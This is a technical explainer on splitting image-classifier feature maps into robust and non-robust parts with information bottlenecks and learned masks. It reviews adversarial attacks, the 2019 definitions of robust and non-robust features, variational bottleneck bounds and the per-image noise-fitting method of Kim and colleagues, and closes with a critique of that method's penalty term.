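# Splitting Learned Representations into Robust and Non-Robust Parts with Information Bottlenecks and Learned Masks

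## What makes a learned feature robust or non-robust?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". To compute the scores, it first computes thousands of intermediate quantities, called features, which it learns from labelled examples. A feature is robust if it stays correlated with the correct class even when someone makes the most harmful small change possible to the image. A non-robust feature also helps to predict the class on ordinary images, but a tiny, well-chosen change to the image removes or reverses the correlation.

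Several research groups have built methods that sort a network's internal activity into a robust part and a non-robust part. The best-known method, from *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2022; presented at NeurIPS 2021), adds random noise inside the network and estimates how much noise each piece of the activity can take before the prediction suffers. Some other methods learn a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the internal activity to keep some of it and remove the rest. Others build the separation into training. The vocabulary behind this work dates from 2019 and was first defined for a somewhat different object.

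### Layers, feature maps and channels

A classifier works in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of learned weights (a filter) slides across the input and produces one number, an activation, at each position. For example, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a filter with the two weights 1 and −1, which gives zero wherever neighbouring pixels match and a non-zero value at a vertical edge. The grid of activations from one filter is a channel, and all of a layer's channels stacked together are its feature map, though some authors use that term for a single channel. Deeper layers usually have more channels on a coarser grid. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, one of the networks that Kim and colleagues studied, has 512 channels.

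*Dive into Deep Learning* explains that training tunes channels to be useful jointly, so a single channel need not have a meaning of its own, such as detecting fur or wheels. Edge detection, for example, may correspond to a direction in channel space, meaning a weighted mixture of several channels.

To study a feature map, researchers split the network in two at a chosen layer $l$. The layers up to the split form a function $f_l$ that turns an image $x$ into a feature map $Z = f_l(x)$. The remaining layers form a function $f_{l+}$ that turns $Z$ into class scores, so the whole network is $f_{l+}(f_l(x))$. Researchers can then edit $Z$, for instance by setting half the channels to zero, and run the remaining layers to see which class the network predicts. Kim and colleagues split the network at the last convolutional layer, reasoning that higher layers hold higher-level concepts.

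### Adversarial examples and how to resist them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The change must stay within a fixed budget, which limits the distance between the original and altered images. Under the $L_\infty$ distance, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, though all of them may change at once. Under the $L_2$ distance, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Kim and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

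Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across many input values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.03 shifts the total by about $92m$, even though each value contributes only $0.03m$ on average.

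Four attacks recur in the literature on splitting:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by the full budget in one step, in whichever direction raises the network's loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each.
- C&W, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising the distance plus a weighted penalty for failing to get the wrong class.
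- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four different attacks, two of them improved forms of PGD, with no settings to tune.

A feature or model may appear robust only because the attack used to test it was too weak. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become the common standard. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, takes its robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

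Standard training fits a network to unmodified examples only. Adversarial training fits it to adversarial examples made during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss, $y$ for the correct label and $S$ for the set of changes that the budget allows. The inner part searches for the most damaging change to each image, in practice with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the damaged images. Adversarial training makes the network more resistant to attack but less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the team's large network reached 95.2% accuracy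 on clean images with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network reached 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels.

Kim and colleagues apply their split to adversarially trained networks by default. Adversarial training has already removed some of these networks' non-robust features, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that it does so systematically. The 45.8% figure suggests that plenty of weakness remains, but a split of an adversarially trained network may differ from a split of a standard one.

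### The definitions of 2019

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave the formal definitions of robust and non-robust features that most later work cites. The setting is binary classification, with images drawn from a data distribution and labels $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ from images to real numbers, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the distribution. Without the rescaling, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

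A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ remains after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

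Here, $\inf$ is the lowest value the attacker can reach, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes allowed to image $x$. Because the $\inf$ is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different change for each image.

A useful non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can perturb the images so that the feature correlates negatively with the true label.

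As an example, suppose that both labels are equally common and that each image is described by two measurements, shape ($s$) and texture ($t$). Shape equals $y$ on 90% of images and $-y$ on the other 10%. Texture is more reliable but much smaller, equaling $0.1y$ on 95% of images and $-0.1y$ on the other 5%. Rescaling both to variance one gives the features $f_s = s$ and $f_t = 10t$. The usefulness of shape is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the usefulness of texture is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

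If an attacker can move each measurement by up to $\epsilon$, the worst move lowers $y \cdot f_s$ by $\epsilon$ and $y \cdot f_t$ by $10\epsilon$.

| Feature | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, $f_s$ | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Texture, $f_t$ | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.1 |

(The last value can fall below −1 because the attacked feature no longer has variance one.) With a budget of 0.2, shape is a robust feature and texture is a useful non-robust one. A classifier that uses only the sign of the texture is right on 95% of clean images and none of the attacked ones, while one that uses only the shape is right on 90% of both. Standard training rewards accuracy on clean images, so it favours texture. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the budget. Texture is robust for any budget below 0.09, so calling a feature robust means little without stating the budget.

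Ilyas and colleagues argued that real image datasets contain many features like this texture, and supported the claim by training networks on relabelled adversarial images. However, they defined usefulness in terms of supervised classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) scored robust and non-robust features under four ways of learning, including ordinary supervised training, and kept the worst score for each kind. On CIFAR-10, these scores were 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On the original supervised measure, the scores were much closer, at 0.854 and 0.823.

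### From functions to channels

These definitions cover any function of the image and give no method for sorting the channels of a feature map. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) notes that most works treat features as the activations of neurons, usually those in the layer just before the final classifier. For example, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) restates the definitions for single units of that layer. This narrower view is convenient because one can list a network's units but not every function of an image. But if the network stores a feature as a mixture of channels, a method that keeps or drops whole channels may be unable to isolate it.

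A single channel can also mix a robust feature with something useless. Suppose the example has a third measurement, $u$, that is +0.1 or −0.1 at random, independently of the label. A channel that computes $(s + 10u)/\sqrt{2}$ has a usefulness of about 0.57, all of it from shape. Under a budget of 0.2 its value drops to about −0.99, because the attacker can flip the sign of $u$. This channel is therefore a useful non-robust feature under the definitions. If a method puts it in the non-robust part, that part will predict the label using entirely robust information. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions admit such combinations, but reply that their experiments rule them out, because a classifier trained only on such combinations would not have generalized to ordinary test images. That seems a fair answer for the datasets they built, but it doesn't rule out such a combination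 in any particular channel of any particular network.

The 2019 definitions average usefulness and robust usefulness over a whole distribution, so a feature is either robust or not for a given distribution and budget. Kim and colleagues instead sort the channels separately for each image, so the same channel can fall in the robust part for one photograph of a dog and in the non-robust part for the next. In the example, shape is robust, with a value of 0.6, even though it indicates the wrong class on one image in ten. Any one of those images, taken alone, would be some reason to reject it.

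The definitions also use the worst change to the pixels, whereas Kim and colleagues use random noise on the feature map. Random noise is much less disruptive because its effects mostly cancel when a unit adds them up. Goodfellow and colleagues tested both kinds of disturbance in training networks to recognise handwritten digits. A network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size on the pixels left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. This noise was added to pixels during training, so the result does not refute a method that adds noise to a feature map afterwards. It does mean that separate evidence is needed before tolerance to noise can be treated as tolerance to attack.

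Even perfectly sorting units into robust and non-robust might not separate the image patterns they respond to. Springer and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a way of measuring the image, from the pattern in the image that it responds to. They propose that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of larger, recognisable patterns, such as the whiskers of a cat. To test this, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for which robust features pointed to the wrong class, so that only non-robust ones could help it. On images rebuilt from the features of robust networks, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, where guessing gives 10%. The design would push the score below chance if the two kinds of feature shared no patterns, so even this small excess supports the idea.

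The definition of a non-robust feature has loosened over the years. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the 2019 idea to many classes by defining non-robust features as those that a tiny perturbation can easily switch from one class to another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* calls a feature non-robust if its value changes greatly under attack, whether or not it correlates with a label over a distribution. A channel could meet this looser test and be useless. Successful attacks also do not always work through useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that do not directly use non-robust features.

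A splitting method will return two parts for any network, whether or not they match the two kinds of feature that Ilyas and colleagues defined. The available evidence on whether they match covers what each part looks like when turned back into an image, how well each part predicts the label when the remaining layers receive it alone, and whether the same channels are assigned to the same part when the settings, the network or the method change.

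## How can added noise show which parts of a representation a prediction needs?

A method that sorts the channels of a feature map has to measure what each channel contributes to a prediction. One way is to replace part of the map with random noise and run the remaining layers on the result. If the network still predicts the right class, the prediction did not need what the noise destroyed. Information theory provides a way to measure the surviving information in bits and an objective for deciding where to put the noise.

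### Information in bits

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a probability distribution $p$ differs from another distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \int p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\, dz$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an image $X$ and a noisy representation $Z$ computed from it, mutual information is an average of KL divergences:

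$$I(Z;X) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big] \Big]$$

Here $p(z|x)$ is the distribution of the representation for one image $x$, and $p(z)$ is its distribution over all images. If $p(z|x)$ were the same for every image, $Z$ would carry no information about the image. The information about the label, $I(Z;Y)$, is defined the same way, with the label in place of the image. A representation that always determines which of ten equally common classes is correct carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the label.

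As an example, take a channel with a single value $x$, which varies across images as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance $n$ to get $z$. The mutual information is then

$$I(Z;X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

Noise with variance 1 leaves 0.5 bit of information, and variance 15 leaves about 0.05 bit. Without noise, the information is infinite because an exact real number can encode unlimited detail. Adding noise makes the amount finite and adjustable.

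These figures are averages over images, and single images can differ a lot from them. When the noise variance is 1, an image with $x = 0$ contributes 0.14 bit and an image with $x = 2$ contributes 1.58 bits, because an activation of 2 is more unusual.

### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a compressed version of a signal that keeps its information about some second quantity. A transcript of a speech recording, for instance, takes far fewer bits than the sound wave but keeps the words. For an image classifier, the second quantity is the label, and the objective is

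$$\max \; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

The first term favours representations that predict the label, and the second penalises all the information they retain about the image, whether or not it helps the prediction. A larger $\beta$ means stronger compression here but weaker compression in Tishby and colleagues' paper, which puts $\beta$ on the label term instead. As they pointed out, no single value of $\beta$ is the right one, so any split based on this objective depends on the value chosen.

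For images and deep networks, both terms are too hard to compute exactly. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each with a bound that a network can be trained to optimise.

The label term depends on $p(y|z)$, the true probability of each label given the representation, which is unknown. Alemi and colleagues put the network's own predicted probabilities $q(y|z)$ in its place. Since the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ cannot be negative, the true probabilities have an average log-likelihood at least as high as the network's, which gives

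$$I(Z;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y|z)\big]$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and it doesn't depend on the representation. The other term is minus the cross-entropy, which is the usual training loss of a classifier. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore raises a lower bound on the label information. The bound can be loose because a channel may hold label information that the remaining layers fail to use, and this information doesn't lower the cross-entropy.

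For the image term, the unknown is $p(z)$, the distribution of the representation over all images. Alemi and colleagues replaced it with a fixed reference distribution $r(z)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The resulting penalty splits into two pieces:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big]\Big] = I(Z;X) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big]$$

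The last term cannot be negative, so the penalty is never smaller than the true mutual information. Tishby and colleagues had already stated that the average is smallest when the reference equals $p(z)$, and that it then equals the mutual information.

This argument works only if the reference is the same for every image. If $r$ changes with $x$, the last piece is no longer a KL divergence and can be negative, so the penalty can fall below the true information. The Gaussian channel with noise variance 1 shows how far:

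| Reference distribution | Average penalty | True information |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 2 (the true distribution of $z$) | 0.5 bit | 0.5 bit |
| Mean 0, variance 1 (fixed, but too narrow) | 0.72 bit | 0.5 bit |
| Mean $x$, variance 1 (different for each image) | 0 bits | 0.5 bit |

With the last reference, the penalty is zero even though the channel still carries half a bit of information about the image. A method that computes its reference from the activations of the image under study may be useful, but this bound doesn't justify calling its penalty mutual information.

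Combining the two bounds gives a loss equal to the cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. Alemi and colleagues trained new layers to minimise this loss, partly to make them harder to attack. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best setting kept only about 45 bits per image and reached 80.12% accuracy. With $\beta$ at zero, the layers kept more than 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%. On handwritten digits, errors rose steeply once the representation held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten classes apart. A prediction can evidently rely on a tiny share of the information a representation usually holds. But these layers were trained with the bottleneck, so the results don't show which parts of an ordinary network's features matter.

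### Fitting noise to a single image

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, applied the same loss to finished networks and left their weights unchanged. Their aim was attribution, which means scoring the parts of an image by their importance for one prediction. They mixed each activation of the feature map $Z$ with noise:

$$\tilde{Z} = \lambda Z + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

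Each channel has its own weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at every position. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation is unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise remains. The noise is Gaussian, with the activation's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across images, so that later layers receive values in their usual range. The same Gaussian is the reference distribution, and the upper bound holds because this distribution is fixed across images.

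For each image, the fit starts with every $\lambda$ at about 0.993, which leaves the prediction almost unaffected. An optimiser then takes ten steps to lower the cross-entropy for the correct class plus $\beta$ times the total penalty. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise. Where the prediction doesn't depend on the signal, lowering $\lambda$ reduces the penalty without raising the cross-entropy. Schulz and colleagues also blur the weights slightly across neighbouring positions, because unblurred fits showed a grid pattern caused by layers that skip positions.

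After the fit, the KL divergence for each activation gives its score in bits. Adding the scores across channels gives bits per location, and resizing the result to match the image gives a heatmap. In one photograph, monkeys' faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to zero.

The scores are overestimates. At $\lambda = 0.5$, signal and noise have equal variance, so if the signal is Gaussian, the true information is 0.5 bit, as in the earlier example. But the penalty averages 0.64 bit, because the mixture has only half the variance of the reference. Schulz and colleagues also treat activations as independent when they aren't, which adds to the overestimate. This is acceptable for their purposes, because a score of zero still means the true information is zero.

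The error matters more in early layers, where activations fit the Gaussian assumption poorly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) moved the bottleneck step by step towards the input of VGG-16 while it classified a photograph of a broom. The inflated penalty made the fit add too much noise, and the broom gradually disappeared from the heatmap.

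### What a score near zero guarantees

If a region scores zero and the network still predicts the correct class, the rest of the feature map was enough, because the later layers received only noise from that region. Schulz and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the region is not necessary for the prediction, but add that the network may still use it when there is no noise. If a photograph shows two dogs, for example, either may be enough for the label "dog", so the fit can discard one even though the prediction without noise uses both.

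The guarantee also holds only if the network still makes the same prediction with the fitted noise added. Schulz and colleagues set $\beta$ relative to $k$, the number of activations in the feature map. At $\beta = 1000/k$ or more, the fit discarded all the information and the probability of the correct class fell to zero. Every region then scores zero, but this doesn't show that the network needs none of them.

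The guarantee covers only scores of exactly zero. Bits add up across independent activations, so 512 channels with 0.05 bit each could together carry about 26 bits, more than enough to single out one class in a thousand. A near-zero total for a whole region is therefore much better evidence than a near-zero score for one channel.

A subtler problem is label leakage. The fit uses the correct label, so the fitted weights carry information about it and inflate the accuracy measured afterwards. ResNet-50, one of the two networks that Schulz and colleagues studied, classified 76.0% of test images correctly before the fit and 98.4% after it, at their preferred setting of $\beta = 10/k$. Adding noise cannot create information about the label, so the noise alone cannot explain this gain. Schulz and colleagues attribute it to the fit removing evidence against the correct class, which requires the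 correct label.

A second version of the method makes a good control because it doesn't use the labels of test images. A separate network is trained on the whole training set to predict the weights $\lambda$ from the feature maps. At the same $\beta$, accuracy was 66.0%, below the original 76.0%. The gap between this and the 98.4% from per-image fitting may partly reflect a less precise fit, but it is a strong reason not to use accuracy after a per-image fit to measure how well the surviving features predict the label.

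Removing contrary evidence also makes low scores ambiguous. If part of an image points towards the wrong class, the fit can cover it with noise and give it a score near zero, just as it would an empty patch of sky. In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that the scores cannot mark evidence against a class, because KL divergences are never negative.

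### How well the scores hold up

Schulz and colleagues compared their method with ten baselines on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using three kinds of test, and it performed best in five of six settings. Its clearest advantage was in locating objects, which they tested by measuring the share of the highest-scored pixels that fell inside a box drawn around the object. On ResNet-50 the share was 0.620, compared with 0.468 for the best baseline and 0.167 for random scores.

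Another test replaced tiles of the image with a constant colour, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the difference in how the class score fell. The margins were small. On VGG-16 with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, the method scored 0.582 and the best baseline scored 0.555. On ResNet-50 with larger tiles, the baseline Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.577 and the method scored 0.573. In the remaining test, which masked random sets of pixels, the method did best once more than 2% of pixels were masked.

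In such tests, a network may fail on a damaged image only because it wasn't trained on similar images. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the highest-scored pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network on what was left. Accuracy dropped when the scores came from the method of Schulz and colleagues. With two well-known alternatives, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, accuracy stayed high until 70% of the pixels were gone. This is fairly good evidence that the fitted noise locates important regions. It is much weaker evidence about individual channels, because all of these tests use scores summed over channels.

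The results also depend on the layer. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, applied the method to different layers of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. For one image, the second layer's heatmap highlighted a barrel, and the heatmaps of two later layers highlighted the top and bottom of some wheels. The further apart two layers were, the less their heatmaps agreed, and no layer gave the best explanation for most images. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted one weight per patch and shared it across all the layers and channels they targeted. Because these weights treat all the channels alike, they can't be used to sort channels. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead puts bottlenecks into a transformer's attention during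 training, which changes the network under study.

Zhu and colleagues add that random sampling leads the fit to different solutions on different runs, and that the choice of $\beta$ can change the explanation entirely. Schulz and colleagues acknowledged slight variation between runs, but their results were less sensitive to $\beta$, at least for regions. Raising $\beta$ tenfold, from $1/k$ to $10/k$, changed the tile scores by no more than 0.002.

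### Unused, noise-tolerant or attack-tolerant

Adding a lot of noise to a unit, such as a channel or a single activation, may leave the prediction intact for several reasons.

If the later layers multiply a unit's value by zero, the prediction does not use that unit, and the fit will add a lot of noise to it because noise lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. It will do so even if the unit is very easy to attack through the pixels or predicts the label well.

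Alternatively, the prediction may use the unit but have a large enough margin that noise rarely changes it. Suppose that a network predicts "dog" whenever the sum of 100 units is above zero, and that each unit has the value 0.1, for a total of 10. If we add independent noise to every unit with a standard deviation of 0.3, three times the unit's value, the noise mostly cancels out in the sum. The total has a standard deviation of 3, so it falls below zero less than once in 2,000 draws. However, if an attacker can lower every unit by just 0.11, the shifts add up, so the total drops to −1 and the prediction changes.

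Whether an attacker can produce that shift depends on the earlier layers. The worst allowed change to the pixels might lower each unit by 0.11 in one network and by only 0.01 in another. The second network's units tolerate worst-case perturbation, at least within that budget. If the two networks have the same activations on clean images and identical later layers, fitting the noise on a clean image gives the same result for both. The noise is added after the earlier layers, so the fit doesn't measure how strongly those layers amplify a small change to the image.

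The gap between random and worst-case changes is large and grows with the number of dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier with $d$ input values, a change in a random direction must typically be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case change to alter the prediction. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, that is a factor of about 55. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and the estimates matched experiments on deep networks. If an attacker can choose the best direction within a random 1% of the dimensions, the change needs to be only about ten times the worst-case length. A simpler calculation in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), for a linear classifier with 2,500 dimensions, puts the gap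 at a factor of at least 15.

Schulz and colleagues treat a high noise level as a sign that the prediction doesn't need a feature. Kim and colleagues, who built their 2021 split on the same ideas, treat it as a sign that the feature is robust. A noise test alone cannot show which interpretation is right for a given channel. Removing the channel and checking whether the class scores change would show whether the prediction uses it. Testing whether the channel withstands attack requires attacking the pixels and measuring how much the channel changes.

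## How does the information-bottleneck split work, step by step?

Kim and colleagues freeze the network's weights and fit only a noise level for each channel of a feature map, separately for every image. The channels that end up with a lot of noise form the robust part, and the rest form the non-robust part.

### The procedure

The method starts from an adversarially trained classifier. Kim and colleagues used the VGG-16 architecture and the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Tiny-ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes). They trained each network against a ten-step PGD attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03. When they tried networks with standard training, far fewer channels fell in the robust part than in the non-robust part. They concluded that the bottleneck cannot separate the features accurately in that setting.

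The feature map comes from the last convolutional layer. For a CIFAR-10 image, the map in the usual VGG-16 layout has 512 channels with 2 by 2 positions each. In WideResNet-28-10, it has 640 channels with 8 by 8 positions each.

For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Compute the feature map $Z = f_l(x)$ and the natural variance $\sigma_{z,k}^2$ of each channel $k$, which is the variance of that channel's own activations.
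2. Give each channel a noise level $\sigma_k$, shared by all its positions. To keep it positive, the algorithm sets $\sigma_k = \log(1 + e^{s_k})$ and adjusts the free parameter $s_k$, which starts at zero.
3. Draw random noise $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, form the noisy map $\tilde{Z} = Z + \sigma \cdot \epsilon$, and run the remaining layers on it.
4. Compute the loss given below and adjust every $s_k$ to reduce it, using Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.1. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the optimiser has taken 200 steps, with fresh noise each time.
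5. Set the threshold $T = \max_k \sigma_{z,k}^2$, the largest natural variance in the map.
6. Give channel $k$ a 1 in the robust mask $i_r$ if $\sigma_k^2 > T$, and a 0 otherwise. The non-robust mask is $i_{nr} = 1 - i_r$.
7. Multiply the clean feature map by each mask to get the robust part $Z_r = i_r \cdot Z$ and the non-robust part $Z_{nr} = i_{nr} \cdot Z$.

The loss has two terms:

$$L = L_{CE}\big(f_{l+}(\tilde{Z}),\, y\big) + \beta L_I, \qquad L_I = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{1}{r_k} + \log r_k - 1\right)$$

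$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy for the true label, and $r_k = \sigma_k^2 / \sigma_{z,k}^2$ is the noise variance of channel $k$ divided by its natural variance. $L_I$, which Kim and colleagues call the information loss, is a KL divergence between two Gaussians, one with the channel's natural variance and one with its noise variance.

Kim and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 for VGG-16 on all three datasets. For WideResNet-28-10, they used 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on SVHN and 0.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. They chose the CIFAR-10 and SVHN values from plots of each part's accuracy against $\beta$, so that accuracy is not independent evidence that the values are right.

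Kim and colleagues add the noise to the full activation, so their fit never removes a channel's signal. In the method of Schulz and colleagues, by contrast, the fit could replace an activation entirely with noise. Kim and colleagues remove channels only at the end, when the masks set them to zero, so their fit doesn't test whether the prediction would hold without a channel, or whether either part is enough by itself.

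The fit uses the true label even for images that the network gets wrong. The adversarially trained VGG-16 classified 79.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 34.0% of Tiny-ImageNet images. For the other 66% of Tiny-ImageNet images, a channel has no correct prediction to preserve, and the fit adjusts the noise to make the true class more likely. Labels leak into the per-image fits of Schulz and colleagues in the same way.

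To study an attacked image, Kim and colleagues run the fit again on the adversarial example, which gets masks of its own.

### Tolerated noise as a sign of robustness

Kim and colleagues treat the fitted noise level as a measure of how much disturbance a channel can tolerate, and they describe $T$ as a maximum tolerance. If the noise in a channel exceeds the largest natural variance of any channel and the network still predicts the true label, they consider the prediction insensitive to disturbances in that channel. If the fit keeps the noise low, they consider the channel brittle.

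They support this reading with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Let $\sigma_r$ be the noise levels of the robust channels, with zeros for the others, and let $\sigma_{nr}$ be the reverse. In slightly simplified notation, the expansion is

$$f_{l+}(Z + \sigma\epsilon) \;\approx\; f_{l+}(Z + \sigma_r\epsilon) + J\,(\sigma_{nr}\epsilon)$$

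where $J$ holds the slopes of the class scores with respect to the feature map. The first term is the network's output with noise in the robust channels only. The second is the error that noise in the non-robust channels adds, and Kim and colleagues argue that enlarging it moves the prediction away from the true label. They later build an attack on this idea.

The expansion is valid only if the non-robust noise is small, and the threshold does not ensure that. Suppose the largest natural variance in a map is 0.20. A channel with a natural variance of 0.05 and a fitted noise variance of 0.19 is then classified as non-robust, although its noise has almost twice the standard deviation of its signal. The expansion would also hold for any other way of dividing the channels into two groups, as long as the noise in the second group was small, so it is not evidence that the channels in the first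 group are robust.

Alemi and colleagues offer a more direct reason to connect noise with robustness. Their networks map each image to a distribution instead of a single point, which makes it harder for small, idiosyncratic perturbations to pass through, and they found these networks more robust to adversarial inputs than ordinary ones. But they trained their networks with noise, whereas Kim and colleagues add noise only while fitting the masks, and the network under attack has none. Alemi and colleagues' result suggests that training with noise can make a network robust, but it doesn't show that a finished network is robust wherever it tolerates noise.

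### What the penalty measures

The arguments from here on are original reasoning from the algorithm as printed, not published findings.

Kim and colleagues derive their loss from the same upper bound as Alemi and colleagues, with its fixed reference distribution. To see whether $L_I$ fits that bound, compare it with the general formula for two Gaussians with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$:

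$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\mathcal{N}(m_1, v_1)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(m_2, v_2)\big] = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{v_1}{v_2} + \frac{(m_1 - m_2)^2}{v_2} + \log\frac{v_2}{v_1} - 1\right]$$

$L_I$ has no term for the difference between the means, so its two Gaussians must share a mean. The noisy features have the image's own clean feature map as their mean, so the reference distribution must have that mean too and moves whenever the image changes. As in the earlier Gaussian example with a moving reference, $L_I$ therefore does not bound the information that the noisy map carries.

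The gap can be large over a whole feature map. If the noise variance in every channel equals the natural variance, $L_I$ is zero, but an activation that varies across images as a Gaussian with that variance still carries half a bit. The VGG-16 map for a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 activations, so if they were all like this and independent, the map would carry 1,024 bits even though $L_I$ is zero.

$L_I$ also orders the two Gaussians differently from the bound. The bound puts the noisy distribution first, but $L_I$ matches the general formula only with the natural variance first and the noise variance second. The next table compares both versions for one Gaussian activation, with penalties in bits.

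| Noise variance ÷ natural variance | Information left | Penalty as printed | Penalty in the bound's order, same means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits | 0.46 bit |
| 1 | 0.50 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 0.16 bit | 0.46 bit | 1.16 bits |
| 16 | 0.04 bit | 1.32 bits | 8.82 bits |

More noise always leaves less information, so a penalty on information would keep falling as noise increased. Both penalties instead rise once the noise variance passes the natural variance. $L_I$ is therefore better understood as a penalty for moving the noise variance away from a preset level, the channel's natural variance. The printed order penalizes heavy noise quite mildly. When the noise variance is 16 times the natural variance, the penalty is 1.32 bits, compared with 8.82 bits in the reverse order.

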